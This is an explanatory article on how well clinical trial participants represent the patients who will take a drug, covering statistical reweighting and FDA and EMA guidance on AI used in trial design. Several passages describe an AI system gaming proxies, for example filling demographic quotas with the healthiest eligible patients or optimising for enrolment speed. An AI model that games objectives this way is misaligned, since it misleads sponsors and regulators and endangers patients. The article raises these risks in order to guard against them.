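Once a trial opens, the patients who join may not be the ones its designers expected. Staff approach only some eligible patients, and some of those decline. *Translating evidence into practice* compared trial participants with real-world patients who met the same eligibility criteria, and concluded that doctors can't reasonably assume the two groups are alike. A sponsor therefore needs to measure who is joining while it can still change the mix. Statisticians can correct the result afterwards for remaining differences, but only under demanding conditions.

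### How closely participants match the target population

The simplest measure is the participation-to-prevalence ratio:

ratio = group's share of trial participants / group's share of people with the disease

For example, *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* estimated that Black people make up 22.9% of US patients with the most common form of glaucoma. If 15% of a trial's participants are Black, the ratio is 0.66. A ratio below 0.8 indicates underrepresentation and one above 1.2 overrepresentation, a convention that *Participation of Black US Residents in Clinical Trials of 24 Cardiovascular Drugs* also uses.

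That band is too strict for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a trial of 200 people should include 10 of them, and the ratio stays inside the band only if the trial includes 8 to 12. A random sample would fall outside the band about 42% of the time.

The ratio requires enrolment data, but a sponsor can calculate the Generalizability Index for Study Traits (GIST) before a trial starts, using eligibility criteria and patient records. The original version, which Chunhua Weng and colleagues introduced in 2014, scores a set of trials on one trait, with a maximum of 1. Suppose 50% of patients are under 65, 30% are 65 to 74, and 20% are 75 or older. If every trial admits the youngest group, 80% admit the middle group and 30% admit the oldest, the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.80. A later version, GIST 2.0, scores a single trial on many criteria at once and accounts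 for links between them, such as the one between age and kidney function. Neither version measures who joins, so a trial that admits people of every age but enrols nobody over 75 can still get a perfect score for age.

Statisticians can also compare whole distributions of characteristics. They pool the participants with a sample of target patients and fit a model that estimates each person's probability of being in the trial from their characteristics. If the two groups are alike, the two sets of probabilities will be similar. Elizabeth Tipton proposed an index in 2014 that measures how much the two sets overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Values above 0.90 count as very high.

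A trial can score very high on Tipton's index even when its patients differ from the target population in a way that changes the result. In the target population from the section on objectives, 60% of patients belong to group A and gain 3 points from the drug, while 40% belong to group B and gain nothing, so the average benefit is 1.8 points. A trial with 90% group A and 10% group B scores √(0.9 × 0.6) + √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.93, but it will report an average benefit of 2.7 points. The participation-to-prevalence ratio is a cruder measure, but it shows the problem more clearly in this case because it is only 0.25 for group B.

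### Matching on age, sex and race but not on kidney function

Here is an invented trial that would satisfy any demographic target.

| | Target population | Trial participants |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 75 or older | 30% | 30% |
| Women | 45% | 45% |
| Black | 20% | 20% |
| Reduced kidney function | 40% | 10% |
| Frail | 25% | 5% |

Suppose the kidneys clear the drug from the body, and it causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients with normal kidney function and 6% of those with reduced function. If 10% of trial participants and 40% of the target population have reduced function, the side effect rate will be 1.5% in the trial and 3% in the target population. An AI system could easily produce this trial by taking the shortcut described earlier, filling quotas for age, sex and race with the healthiest people who qualify, because the quotas are also only a proxy for how well the participants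 represent the target population.

Matching enrolment to the population on each characteristic separately can also miss underrepresented combinations of characteristics. IntuitionLabs' *Clinical Trial Diversity Statistics 2026 by Race & Age* (2026) cites FDA figures for US sites in the trials that supported drug approvals from 2015 to 2019. Black people made up an average of 16.3% of participants, more than their 13.4% share of the US population. But their share was 6 percentage points lower among participants aged 65 and over than among younger ones, and many of the drugs Black patients might take treat diseases of old age.

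Adding more quotas soon becomes impractical. Six yes-or-no characteristics make 64 combinations, so a trial of 2,000 people would have an average of 31 people in each. It makes more sense to set quotas for only the few characteristics most likely to change the drug's benefits or harms, based on what is known about how it works. Francisco Beca of QuantHealth told AJMC that the gap between the data sponsors collect and what clinicians need is widest for patients with several illnesses.

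### Carrying the result over to the target population

Transportability covers the conditions and methods for carrying an effect estimated in a trial over to another population. Issa Dahabreh and colleagues set out the main methods in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018). The methods combine the trial's full data with the baseline characteristics of a sample of target patients, none of whom need to have taken the drug. Four conditions have to hold:

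- The trial measured the drug's effect correctly in its own participants.
- Participants and target patients with the same measured characteristics would respond alike, on average.
- Every kind of patient in the target population had some chance of joining the trial.
- The treatment is the same in both settings, and being in a trial doesn't itself change the outcome.

The last condition can fail because trial staff see patients often and remind them to take their pills. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (2024) deals with that problem. The second condition is the hardest to defend because nobody can check it from the trial's data.

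Suppose 4,000 people join the trial of the group A and group B drug, and the sponsor has records for 4,000 patients from the target population. Statisticians can weight each participant by the inverse of the odds that someone in their group is in the trial.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | 3,600 | 400 |
| Patients in the target sample | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Odds of being in the trial | 1.5 | 0.25 |
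| Weight per participant | 0.67 | 4 |
| Participants after weighting | 2,400 | 1,600 |

The weighted trial has the target population's 60/40 mix, and the estimated benefit falls from 2.7 points to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8. The cost is precision, because the answer now leans heavily on 400 people. A standard formula gives the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 4,000² / (3,600 × 0.67² + 400 × 4²) ≈ 2,000

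That figure understates the loss in this example, because group B has more events and so more random variation. With the risks given earlier, the trial's estimate of the benefit is 2.7 points (margin of error ±1.8), and the reweighted estimate is 1.8 points (±3.3). The benefit is statistically significant among participants, but it could be zero in the target population.

In outcome modelling, statisticians fit one model to the drug arm and another to the control arm, use both to predict how each target patient would fare with and without the drug, and average the differences. With only two groups, this also gives 1.8 points. With many characteristics, weighting and outcome modelling can disagree. Weights become extreme when some kinds of patient are rare in the trial, and an outcome model can be wrong about patients unlike those it was fitted to. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches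 and give a valid estimate in large samples if either the weighting model or the outcome model is correct.

If the trial enrolled nobody from group B, reweighting can't help because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. An outcome model is more dangerous here because, even when fitted only to group A, it will still predict a 3-point benefit for everyone, with a narrow margin of error and perhaps no warning. An AI system that applies trial results to other patients should have to report how many participants resembled each kind of target patient.

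Even with enough participants of every kind, statisticians must decide whether the absolute difference or the ratio carries over to other patients. The two give different predictions when baseline risk changes, as in the enrichment examples. For patients like those in group A but with half the untreated risk, a constant difference would mean a 3-point benefit, while a constant ratio would mean 1.5 points. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (2022) works out what follows if the ratio carries over. The sponsor should choose between the two assumptions before seeing the results.

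Unmeasured differences between participants and target patients require a sensitivity analysis, as in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019). Statisticians assume that target patients gain less than participants with the same measured characteristics, then calculate how much less they would have to gain for the conclusion to change. If target patients gain 1 point less, the 1.8-point benefit falls to 0.8 points.

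### What changed in real cases

The best-known example is ACTG 320, a trial that randomized 1,156 people with HIV in 1996 and helped establish combination therapy. In 2010 Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart reweighted the trial's data to match the age, sex and race of Americans infected with HIV in 2006. The hazard ratio for AIDS or death rose from 0.51 to 0.57, so the drugs still looked very effective. But the upper end of the confidence interval rose from 0.77 to 1.00, and the correction covered only the characteristics they could match.

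The difference was larger in some cancer patients. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* used machine learning to sort patients in health records by their risk of dying, then emulated 11 major cancer trials in each risk group. Patients at low or medium risk had survival times and treatment benefits close to those in the original trials, while high-risk patients had shorter survival times and smaller benefits. Because this was emulation rather than reweighting, confounding could explain part of the difference. The results still suggest that a single average correction can hide which patients the trial is least informative about.

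Applying a trial's result to other patients is easier when the trial keeps records on the people who decline to take part. The Coronary Artery Surgery Study of the 1970s randomized 780 people to bypass surgery or drug treatment and also followed about 1,300 eligible patients who refused randomization. *Generalizing causal inferences from individuals in randomized trials to all trial-eligible individuals* (2017) draws on that study, and its methods require only baseline characteristics from those who decline. A trial can collect these cheaply at screening if patients agree.

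### Watching enrolment as it happens

Reweighting can't add patients who never enrolled, so the sponsor has to notice a shortage early. In a hypothetical trial, 40% of eligible patients have reduced kidney function.

| Stage | Normal kidney function | Reduced kidney function | Share with reduced function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Flagged by the screening software | 540 | 320 | 37% |
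| Approached by staff | 432 | 160 | 27% |
| Consented | 216 | 80 | 27% |
| Enrolled | 194 | 64 | 25% |
| Stayed to the end | 175 | 51 | 23% |

The final share alone would show a problem but not its cause. Most of the loss happens when staff decide whom to approach, so retraining the software would help little. A simpler consent form would also help little, because both groups consent at the same rate. The sponsor could ask staff to record why they passed over each patient. Losses after enrolment also matter because the comparison between the arms is no longer fair if different kinds of people drop out of each one.

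A sponsor also needs to decide in advance what will trigger action. For example, it might investigate if fewer than 30 of the first 100 participants have reduced kidney function. If these patients are on course to make up 40% of the trial, this rule will trigger a false alarm less than 2% of the time. If they are on course to make up 25%, it will trigger an investigation about 85% of the time. The protocol could then require more home visits, payment for transport or new sites and, if those fail, reserve some of the remaining places for these patients.

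Staff can do all of this without seeing any results by arm, so it doesn't raise the trial's false-positive rate. In its December 2025 guidance on participation, FDA advises pre-specifying criteria for adjusting the enrolment of particular subgroups, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025).

If an AI system chose the sites or patients, its forecasts are also worth checking. SCOPE Summit's *Fairness-Aware AI* (2026), an article from a conference organizer, suggests comparing the predicted mix of participants with the actual one. Few sponsors seem to make even the basic comparison between the people enrolled and the people who have the disease. DecenTrialz's *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026* (2026), from a company that sells recruitment services, cites an unnamed survey in which only about a quarter of trial professionals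 said their organizations compare the demographics of the two groups.

### US rules on diversity action plans

In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which requires sponsors to submit a diversity action plan for pivotal studies, which are meant to support approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website*, a plan must give enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, explain the reasons for those goals, and describe how the sponsor intends to meet them. The requirement covers only studies that start enrolling at least 180 days after FDA publishes final guidance.

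In a June 2024 draft, the FDA told sponsors to base their goals on US population data even for global trials, according to Pink Sheet's *Diversity Enrichment*. Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that even a sponsor studying a disease with a very uniform patient population would have to submit a plan and explain its narrower goals in it.

In January 2025 FDA took the draft off its website, days after President Trump signed an executive order against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. FDA restored it in February under a court order, adding a disclaimer that rejected "gender ideology". FDA Law Blog's *Clinical Research Representation* (2025) noted in June that the draft appeared to be gone again, and Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, wrote a year later that FDA had not restored it. Yet the web page for FDA's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment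 of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) was still online in August 2026, labelled "Not for implementation". FDA had probably kept the page but not the document, because The Front Room's *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations*, an entry in an anonymous online library of guidance, records that the link to the PDF was broken in May 2026.

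FDA missed the June 2025 legal deadline for final guidance and still hadn't issued any by late August 2026. The law remained in force, but without final guidance sponsors had no duty to submit a plan. AgencyIQ's *Status check* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now the health secretary, told senators during the confirmation hearings in early 2025 that he would finalize the guidance. A report accompanying the House's 2027 funding bill directs FDA to keep implementing the law, but Newberger and colleagues point out that such reports aren't legally binding. They add that some sponsors have kept submitting plans although they don't have to.

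Meanwhile, FDA has issued final guidance that takes a broader view of representativeness and doesn't require a plan. *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025) covers sex, race, ethnicity, age and where people live, as well as organ dysfunction, other illnesses, disability and extremes of weight. In July 2026 FDA finalized three more documents, which cover needless exclusions from cancer trials, including those based on laboratory values and on how well patients function day to day (described in Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). These documents are more useful for the invented trial above than the 2024 draft because they address kidney function directly.

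### The dispute over demographic targets

Most people in this dispute agree that trial participants should resemble the patients who will take the drug. FDA Law Blog calls diversity in trials a "scientific and public health imperative". Martin Makary, who led the FDA under Trump until 2026, told an interviewer that anyone who makes recommendations for a population should have results from that population. AJMC reports that House Republicans also support the plans but distance them from diversity programmes.

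The disagreement is mostly about whether demographic targets are the right way to make trials representative. One objection is that race is a crude stand-in for biology, and that kidney function or a gene that affects drug metabolism would be more informative. That is often true, but race and income also track things that records capture poorly, such as late diagnosis and interrupted treatment, which can change how well a drug works in practice. Robert Califf, who ran FDA when it issued the 2024 draft, said that the push for diverse trials might distract from unequal health care, and that reducing that inequality would also fix the trials (Pink Sheet, *Clinical Trial Diversity Campaign Distracting From Health Equity Problems, Califf Says*).

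In the 2013 paper *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Kenneth Rothman and colleagues argued that scientists generalize by understanding how causes work, not by making a study sample resemble the population. They have a point about small groups. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a representative trial of 2,000 people has 50 of them in each arm. If the risk of the outcome is 20%, the margin of error on the drug's effect in that group is about ±16 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. A sponsor who wants to know whether the drug works in that group has to enrol far more than a proportional share.

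More subgroup comparisons also produce more false positives, and King & Spalding complains that FDA's 2025 guidance doesn't explain how to tell a real difference between groups from one due to chance.

How much longer enrolment takes depends on how closely the trial must match its target population. Suppose a trial needs 2,000 people, and its sites can find 150 patients a month from group A and 50 from group B. If it enrols patients as they arrive, it will fill in 10 months with 25% from group B. Matching the target population's 40% would take 16 months, because the trial would need 800 patients from group B. The sponsor could instead accept 25% and reweight the result.

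| Group B's share of 2,000 participants | Effective sample after reweighting to 40% |
|---|---|
| 40% | 2,000 |
| 25% | 1,786 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 559 |
| 1% | 122 |

With 25% of patients from group B, enrolling another 240 people would make up for the lost precision, and the trial would finish in just over 11 months. At the $40,000 per day of delay cited earlier, that would save about $6 million compared with an exact match. The estimate for group B would be less precise, at about ±6.6 points instead of ±5.5. But a trial with only 1% from group B would give the statisticians almost no group B data to reweight, and setting a minimum of 25% would add almost no time for this sponsor.

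## Meeting the requirements of the FDA and the EMA

Neither the FDA nor the EMA has a binding rule on what an AI system may optimize when it helps to design a trial. Sponsors must meet the ordinary legal requirements for trials whatever software they use, and both agencies have published advice on showing that an AI model is reliable enough for its intended use. Most of this advice concerns the accuracy of the model's output. It helps to prevent prediction errors, but a sponsor could follow nearly all of it and still have a system that selects the wrong patients because it makes accurate predictions in pursuit of the wrong objective.

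### FDA's seven steps

The main US document is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025), a draft guidance. It covers AI that produces information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In June 2026, FDA's drug centre still called it a draft on its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and FDA doesn't appear to have finalized it since. Sponsors have reason to follow it anyway. In *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), a notice about a planned pilot, FDA says it will apply the draft's considerations.

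The draft sets out seven steps for establishing that a model is credible, meaning there is enough evidence to trust its performance in a particular role. FDA illustrates the first three with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home instead.

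Step 1 is to define the question, which here is who can safely skip the night in hospital. Step 2 is to define the context of use, the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. For Drug A, the model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and nothing else affects the decision.

Step 3 is to assess the model risk, which combines two ratings. Influence is how much the model's evidence counts compared with other evidence, and consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be. Both are high for Drug A, so the model risk is high. The decision relies only on the model, and a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment. In FDA's other example, AI checks how full a manufacturer's drug vials are. A wrong answer would also be serious, but staff measure a sample from every batch themselves, so the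 model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

In step 4, the sponsor plans how to test the model. The plan describes the model, the data used to develop it, and how the sponsor trained it and will test it on independent data, for example from another trial or health system. If people will review the model's output, the sponsor should test the people and the software together. The FDA expects stricter standards and more detail for riskier models.

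The FDA's Drug A example stops at step 3, but some invented numbers show why the choice of performance measure matters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction, and the model sends 700 people home, including 2 of those 20. Of the people sent home, 99.7% would not have the reaction, compared with about 98% if the 700 were chosen at random. Sensitivity distinguishes the model from random choice much better, because the model keeps 18 of the 20 in hospital and random choice would keep only about 6.

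The sponsor also needs a lot of data to show that a serious reaction is rare. If 300 people whom the model rates as low risk all have no serious reaction, their true risk could still be as high as about 1%. To show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, the sponsor would need about 3,000 such people, far more than an early trial enrols.

Step 5 is to carry out the plan, and step 6 is to report the results and any departures from the plan. The sponsor may submit the report or keep it in case FDA asks for it, depending on what the two have agreed. Step 7 is to decide whether the model is good enough. If it isn't, the sponsor can rely less on the model by adding other evidence, test it more rigorously or give it more data, add safeguards, try another modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. For Drug A, a safeguard might be a nurse who checks on everyone at home that evening.

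### Applying the first three steps to a model that selects participants

Suppose a sponsor uses a model to predict each patient's risk of a heart attack and admits only patients above a cut-off to a confirmatory trial. The risk rating depends on how the sponsor words the question in step 1.

| | Narrow question | Broad question |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which patients are likely to have a heart attack during the trial? | Which patients will gain more from the drug than they lose? |
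| Context of use | The model alone decides who is above the cut-off | The model alone decides which patients the trial will provide evidence about |
| Influence | High | High for patients below the cut-off, because the trial has no data on them |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Low, because the trial just has fewer heart attacks than planned | High, because doctors may give the drug to people it harms |
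| Model risk | Probably medium | High |

FDA says that sponsors should rate the consequence based on the question, without considering how they will use the model. A sponsor that chooses the narrow question can therefore reach a lower rating for the same software. It might do so in good faith, since the narrow question describes exactly what the model predicts. FDA can disagree, and it strongly encourages sponsors to discuss the rating early.

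The broad question is the right one for a confirmatory trial. In the earlier example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes bleeds, doctors could harm patients by applying the trial's result to everyone, even if a model predicted risk accurately.

FDA's vial example suggests a way to reduce the model's influence. Measuring a sample from each batch provides evidence that doesn't depend on the AI, and enrolling a random sample of patients from below the cut-off would do the same. In its guidance on enrichment, FDA already encourages sponsors to include some marker-negative patients. But the sample has to be large enough to be useful. In the group A and group B example, even 900 group B patients per arm left a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points.

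Step 4 helps less with this kind of failure. The FDA wants the data used to develop a model to include enough representative participants, which should make the model's predictions more accurate for everyone. But a sponsor can train a model on representative records and then use it to exclude most of the people in those records from the trial.

### Loss functions and the objective of the trial

A model learns by minimizing a loss function, a formula that scores its mistakes. For example, if a model predicts that a site will enrol 10 patients and the site enrols 12, a squared-error loss scores the mistake as 4. In step 4, the FDA asks sponsors to describe, "as appropriate", any loss functions used to design and optimize the model, and it also mentions the loss function among the training settings.

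Whether the answer reveals the objective of the whole trial depends on how the software works. FRAMM, the site-selection system, was trained to maximize enrolment plus a weighted diversity term, so a proper description of its training would include that formula. In Trial Pathfinder, the statistical model fitted to patient records is separate from the rule that keeps or drops eligibility criteria, so a sponsor could fully describe the model without mentioning the rule.

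Many commercial systems probably have a similar structure. One part forecasts enrolment at each site, and its loss function penalizes bad forecasts. Another part picks the 50 sites that should fill the trial soonest. The preference for speed is entirely in the second part, which may be ordinary software with no loss function.

Step 2 is more likely to reveal the objective, because FDA wants a detailed account of how the sponsor will use the model's outputs. An honest answer for Trial Pathfinder would have to mention the rule about hazard ratios. FDA still doesn't explicitly ask what weight each aim had, how many other designs the system scored, or what the objective left out. It defines AI as a system that works towards "human-defined objectives", but doesn't tell the sponsor to list them in any of the seven steps.

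A sponsor can volunteer this information by including in its step 4 plan the details it would register before enrolment. The FDA could then ask, for example, why the objective had no term for patients over 75.

### Are site selection and recruitment only operational?

The FDA excludes AI that sponsors use for operational efficiency, such as for internal workflows, resource allocation and writing regulatory submissions. The exclusion applies only if the AI doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. The table shows how the exclusion probably applies to several uses.

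| Use of AI | Covered by the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing up a protocol that people have already designed | No | It is close to FDA's own example of drafting a submission |
| Forecasting how many staff a site needs | No | It is resource allocation |
| Ranking sites by predicted enrolment speed | Unclear | The choice of sites can change the result, but the ranking isn't evidence about the drug |
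| Searching records for eligible patients, with staff checking the list | Unclear | It affects who enrols, but randomization still makes the arms comparable |
| Scoring patients to decide who may enrol | Yes | It determines which patients the result describes |
| Grading biopsies for the primary endpoint | Yes | It produces the trial's data |

TOPCAT is a good reason to include site selection. A tool that ranked the trial's sites by speed would have favoured those with doubtful data, so such a tool can affect the reliability of results.

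The draft may cover AI used for site selection. It applies only to AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions, which could exclude site selection because a list of fast hospitals contains no information about the drug. But FDA defines those decisions broadly, including steps that sponsors take under its authority, such as investigational new drug applications. Sponsors file these applications before testing a new drug in people, and they include the trial's protocol.

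FDA doesn't say whether "reliability" means only that results are correct for the people enrolled or that they also hold for future patients. Only under the second meaning does the draft cover a recruitment tool that misses patients with sparse records, because missing them can reduce external validity but leaves internal validity intact.

Companies already tend to treat these uses as operational. In its recommendations for FDA's pilot, ACRO (2026), a trade association for the contract research organizations that run trials for sponsors, listed finding participants and screening them for eligibility among its examples of "well-defined operational challenges" for AI. It also wanted pilot participants to state the model's context of use, its influence and the consequence of failure, as the draft suggests. Outside the pilot, many sponsors will probably treat site-selection and recruitment tools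 as exempt unless FDA tells them otherwise. FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask early.

### What the EMA asks for

The EMA finished its main document, the *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024), sooner than the FDA. It calls systems that affect patients' safety "high patient risk" and those that substantially affect regulators' decisions "high regulatory impact", and a system can be both. Like the FDA, the EMA relates risk to the context of use and the AI's degree of influence, and it advises sponsors to contact regulators early if a system could affect the balance of a drug's benefits and risks.

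The heart attack score would probably have high regulatory impact in a pivotal trial, since approval depends on that trial's result. If the drug's label later included instructions for doctors to use the score to choose patients, the EMA would also regard it as a high patient risk, because the agency puts any use of AI that concerns a drug's indication or dosing in both categories. The EMA also wants guidance that doctors can evaluate critically, and a fallback in case the technology fails.

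EMA may ask for such a system's full model architecture, development and testing logs, training data and a description of the data processing, unless it has already qualified the model for that use, as it did with AIM-NASH. Regulators can request these when the sponsor applies to run the trial or market the drug, or during an inspection. In its draft, FDA mostly asks for descriptions.

EMA treats models that analyse a trial's data as part of the statistical analysis. For pivotal trials it sets these conditions:

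- Before using a model in a high-impact role, such as for the primary endpoint, the sponsor should test it on newly collected data from a similar setting or population.
- The model can't keep learning during the trial, and any change to it requires contact with the regulator and an amended analysis plan.
- The sponsor must freeze and document the model before unblinding. If it changes the model without having planned to after opening the data, the results count as post hoc and can't confirm that the drug works.

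These protect strongly against picking a favourable analysis after seeing the results. They don't prevent a poor choice of population or endpoint at the start, because a sponsor can freeze a model that selects the wrong patients.

One recommendation does apply to the design stage. When a sponsor uses an estimate from an early trial to plan a later one, EMA wants that estimate to be statistically robust. It also wants exploratory analyses in early trials to account for the number of comparisons. Choosing the best of twenty candidates raises the same problem of multiple comparisons. This advice concerns data from early trials, but the same correction makes sense for a search of health records.

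EMA also comes closer than FDA to asking about external validity. Some AI systems used in trials are medical devices and may already be approved for ordinary care. EMA says they may have to meet further requirements in a trial, to protect participants and the integrity of the results, "including their generalisability". Elsewhere it asks whether a model performs well in the target population, but good performance there does not ensure that the trial's results generalise, because a model can accurately predict the risk of all patients, including those it excludes from the trial.

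According to the section on clinical trials, the protocol's assessment of benefits and risks should reflect how AI affects the trial's design and conduct, though the section doesn't specifically discuss site selection or eligibility criteria. A sponsor could use the assessment to explain what its objective leaves out.

### The joint principles and EMA's planned guidance

In January 2026 the two agencies published ten shared principles. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) describes each in a sentence or two. Several are familiar advice, such as that AI should follow ethical values and existing standards, that developers should document their data, and that checks should be proportionate to the risk. Others call for expertise in both the AI and the medical problem, good engineering, monitoring over time, and plain-language information for users and patients.

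Two of the principles could help expose a bad objective. Under one, the sponsor should clearly define the context of use, including why it is using the AI. An answer such as "to fill the trial in nine months" would show that the sponsor is focused on the speed of enrolment. Under the other, performance tests should cover the whole system, including how people interact with it, and use measures suited to its purpose. For a site-selection system, this could mean checking the quality of each site's data as well as the enrolment forecasts. But the principles are too short to settle such questions, and they aren't legally binding, according to *Life Sciences and Healthcare* by the law firm Osborne Clarke, although the firm expects them to shape what both agencies look for in submissions.

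European regulators are preparing more detailed guidance on AI in clinical development. In its notes of a 2 June meeting with companies, EMA (2026) reported that the guidance was still at the scoping and drafting stage. Regulators were preparing a concept paper for public consultation and aimed to complete the guidance in 2027. Participants discussed covering applications both to run a trial and to market a drug. Covering both would be useful because regulators reviewing a trial application can still have the design changed before anyone enrols. Once they see a marketing application, they can only respond to patients missing from the trial by narrowing the label or asking for another trial.

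EMA invited companies to comment in writing or at a forum on AI and data, held on 12 and 13 November 2026. The update log on EMA's *Multi-annual artificial intelligence workplan*, now the main page for its AI material, ends the day before the forum and contains no mention of a concept paper. EMA doesn't appear to have published the forum's conclusions yet. Until it does, sponsors planning a European trial have to work from the reflection paper and the joint principles.

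### EU legislation

The proposed EU Biotech Act could give some of this guidance a firmer legal basis. EMA's notes of a February meeting list the proposal's implications among the topics of its presentation on AI guidance (EMA, 2026). At the June meeting, companies asked what legal status a planned Q&A on AI in drug safety monitoring would have under the Act. According to EMA, regulators replied that it would contribute to the guidance under the Act. The Act's effect on trial design will depend on its final text.

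The EU AI Act is already law, but it exempts AI systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption might cover a tool that a company builds only to plan its own trials, but probably not a commercial product that hospitals also use to manage patients. Software that counts as a medical device can fall into the Act's high-risk category. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a trial run mainly to win approval for a drug.

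An exempt tool still has to comply with the rules on medicines. The EMA holds the sponsor responsible for ensuring that every algorithm, model and dataset is fit for purpose, and warns that its requirements can be stricter than normal data science practice.

### FDA's pilots in 2026

In its April notice, FDA proposed a pilot to test whether AI can make early-phase trials faster and improve decisions in them. Possible uses include recruiting patients, selecting them by biomarker, adjusting doses and monitoring safety. FDA asked for comments by 29 May and then extended the deadline (2026). FDA (2026) says its web pages now call AI "Super Intelligence" because of a September 2026 executive order.

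The notice is mostly a list of questions, many of them about how to measure success. Some of the suggested measures are proxies of the kind that AI systems exploit:

- FDA asks how to measure efficiency, with time to initiation, enrolment or completion as examples. A trial can improve on all three by recruiting unusual patients.
- It asks how to measure agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions. High agreement may only show that the AI reproduces old habits, as with the language models that imitated past eligibility criteria.
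- It asks how to measure a fall in late-stage failures that better early decisions have brought about. This is closer to what matters, but it takes years to observe, and a company could also achieve it by dropping every risky drug.

The FDA also asks how AI performs across patient populations and sites, and about fairness across demographic and clinical subgroups. None of its questions directly addresses whether a trial's participants resemble the people who would take the drug. That omission matters less in a first trial of a new drug, where a narrow population can be reasonable, than in a confirmatory trial. But if the pilot's measures become the standard way to judge AI in trials, sponsors may use them in later phases too.

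Industry and academic commenters asked the FDA to clarify the pilot's objectives, set up a governance structure and consider aligning its thinking with that of other regulators, according to RAPS. ACRO suggested that each participant name one main use of AI, with endpoints fixed in advance, a risk tier and safeguards suited to that tier. It warned that a pilot confined to well-resourced sites might show only how AI performs under ideal conditions, and asked that later phases include community sites.

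ACRO also pointed out that many early-phase delays have nothing to do with algorithms. It wants FDA to assess AI alongside simpler improvements, such as faster start-up procedures. That would be a fairer test, because a pilot that compared AI with an unimproved old process could credit the software with gains that better paperwork would have produced. (ACRO has interests of its own here. It asked FDA to let its members join the pilot directly and not only as contractors to sponsors.)

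FDA's other project concerns real-time trials. FDA launched two in April, one of an AstraZeneca drug for lymphoma and one of an Amgen drug for small cell lung cancer (Axios, 2026, *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time*). AstraZeneca's is a phase 2 trial called TRAVERSE, in patients with untreated mantle cell lymphoma (Beaney, 2026, *FDA launches pilot for real-time clinical trials*). Both trials use software from Paradigm Health, and FDA had already received and validated signals from AstraZeneca's trial, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen* (2026).

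Jeremy Walsh, then FDA's chief AI officer, said the approach could save "months, if not years" (Bloomberg Law, *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI*, 2026). FDA will see high-level signals about safety and efficacy but won't collect all the data on individual patients. These trials test a faster way of getting results to FDA, so they will provide little evidence about AI that designs trials or selects patients.

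FDA and the sponsor agree in advance which endpoints FDA will see, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*. This makes it harder to switch to a more flattering endpoint later, but frequent looks at the data can raise the chance of a false positive. If a sponsor tests a useless drug at the usual 5% level at ten evenly spaced points in the trial and stops at the first significant result, that chance is about 19%. Any trial that lets people act on early results therefore needs stopping rules that correct for the number of looks.

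It is uncertain who will continue this work. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that commissioner Martin Makary, acting chief information officer Sridhar Mantha and Walsh had all left. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft names as its contact at FDA's drug centre, told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of FDA-wide AI work were unclear. This could delay the final guidance and any answer on whether it covers site selection and recruitment.

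### Proportionate or stricter rules

Companies mostly accept that AI in drug development needs rules. *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* (2025), from the European industry federation EFPIA, calls for robust governance as AI becomes a bigger part of regulatory decisions. At the June meeting, industry associations asked EMA for practical requirements that get stricter as risk increases, and for clarity about validation, documentation and systems that change over time.

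The argument for proportionate rules is good. A tool that schedules appointments doesn't need the same documentation as one that decides who can skip a night in hospital. Heavy requirements would also burden small companies most, and ACRO, citing the research firm IQVIA, says these companies started 68% of trials in 2025. Strict rules can also disadvantage patients, because a sponsor that avoided a screening tool like RECTIFIER due to the paperwork would miss many eligible people who might have wanted to join.

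There is a reasonable case for stricter rules on AI in trial design, though published calls for them are hard to find. Under FDA's draft, the sponsor proposes its own risk rating and may not have to submit the report on its model unless FDA asks for it. Nearly all the clinical tools on EMA's list of AI uses are confidential, so outside researchers can't check them. A site-selection tool can go unreviewed if the sponsor calls it operational. If a bad objective leads to a narrow trial, the trial may still succeed, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

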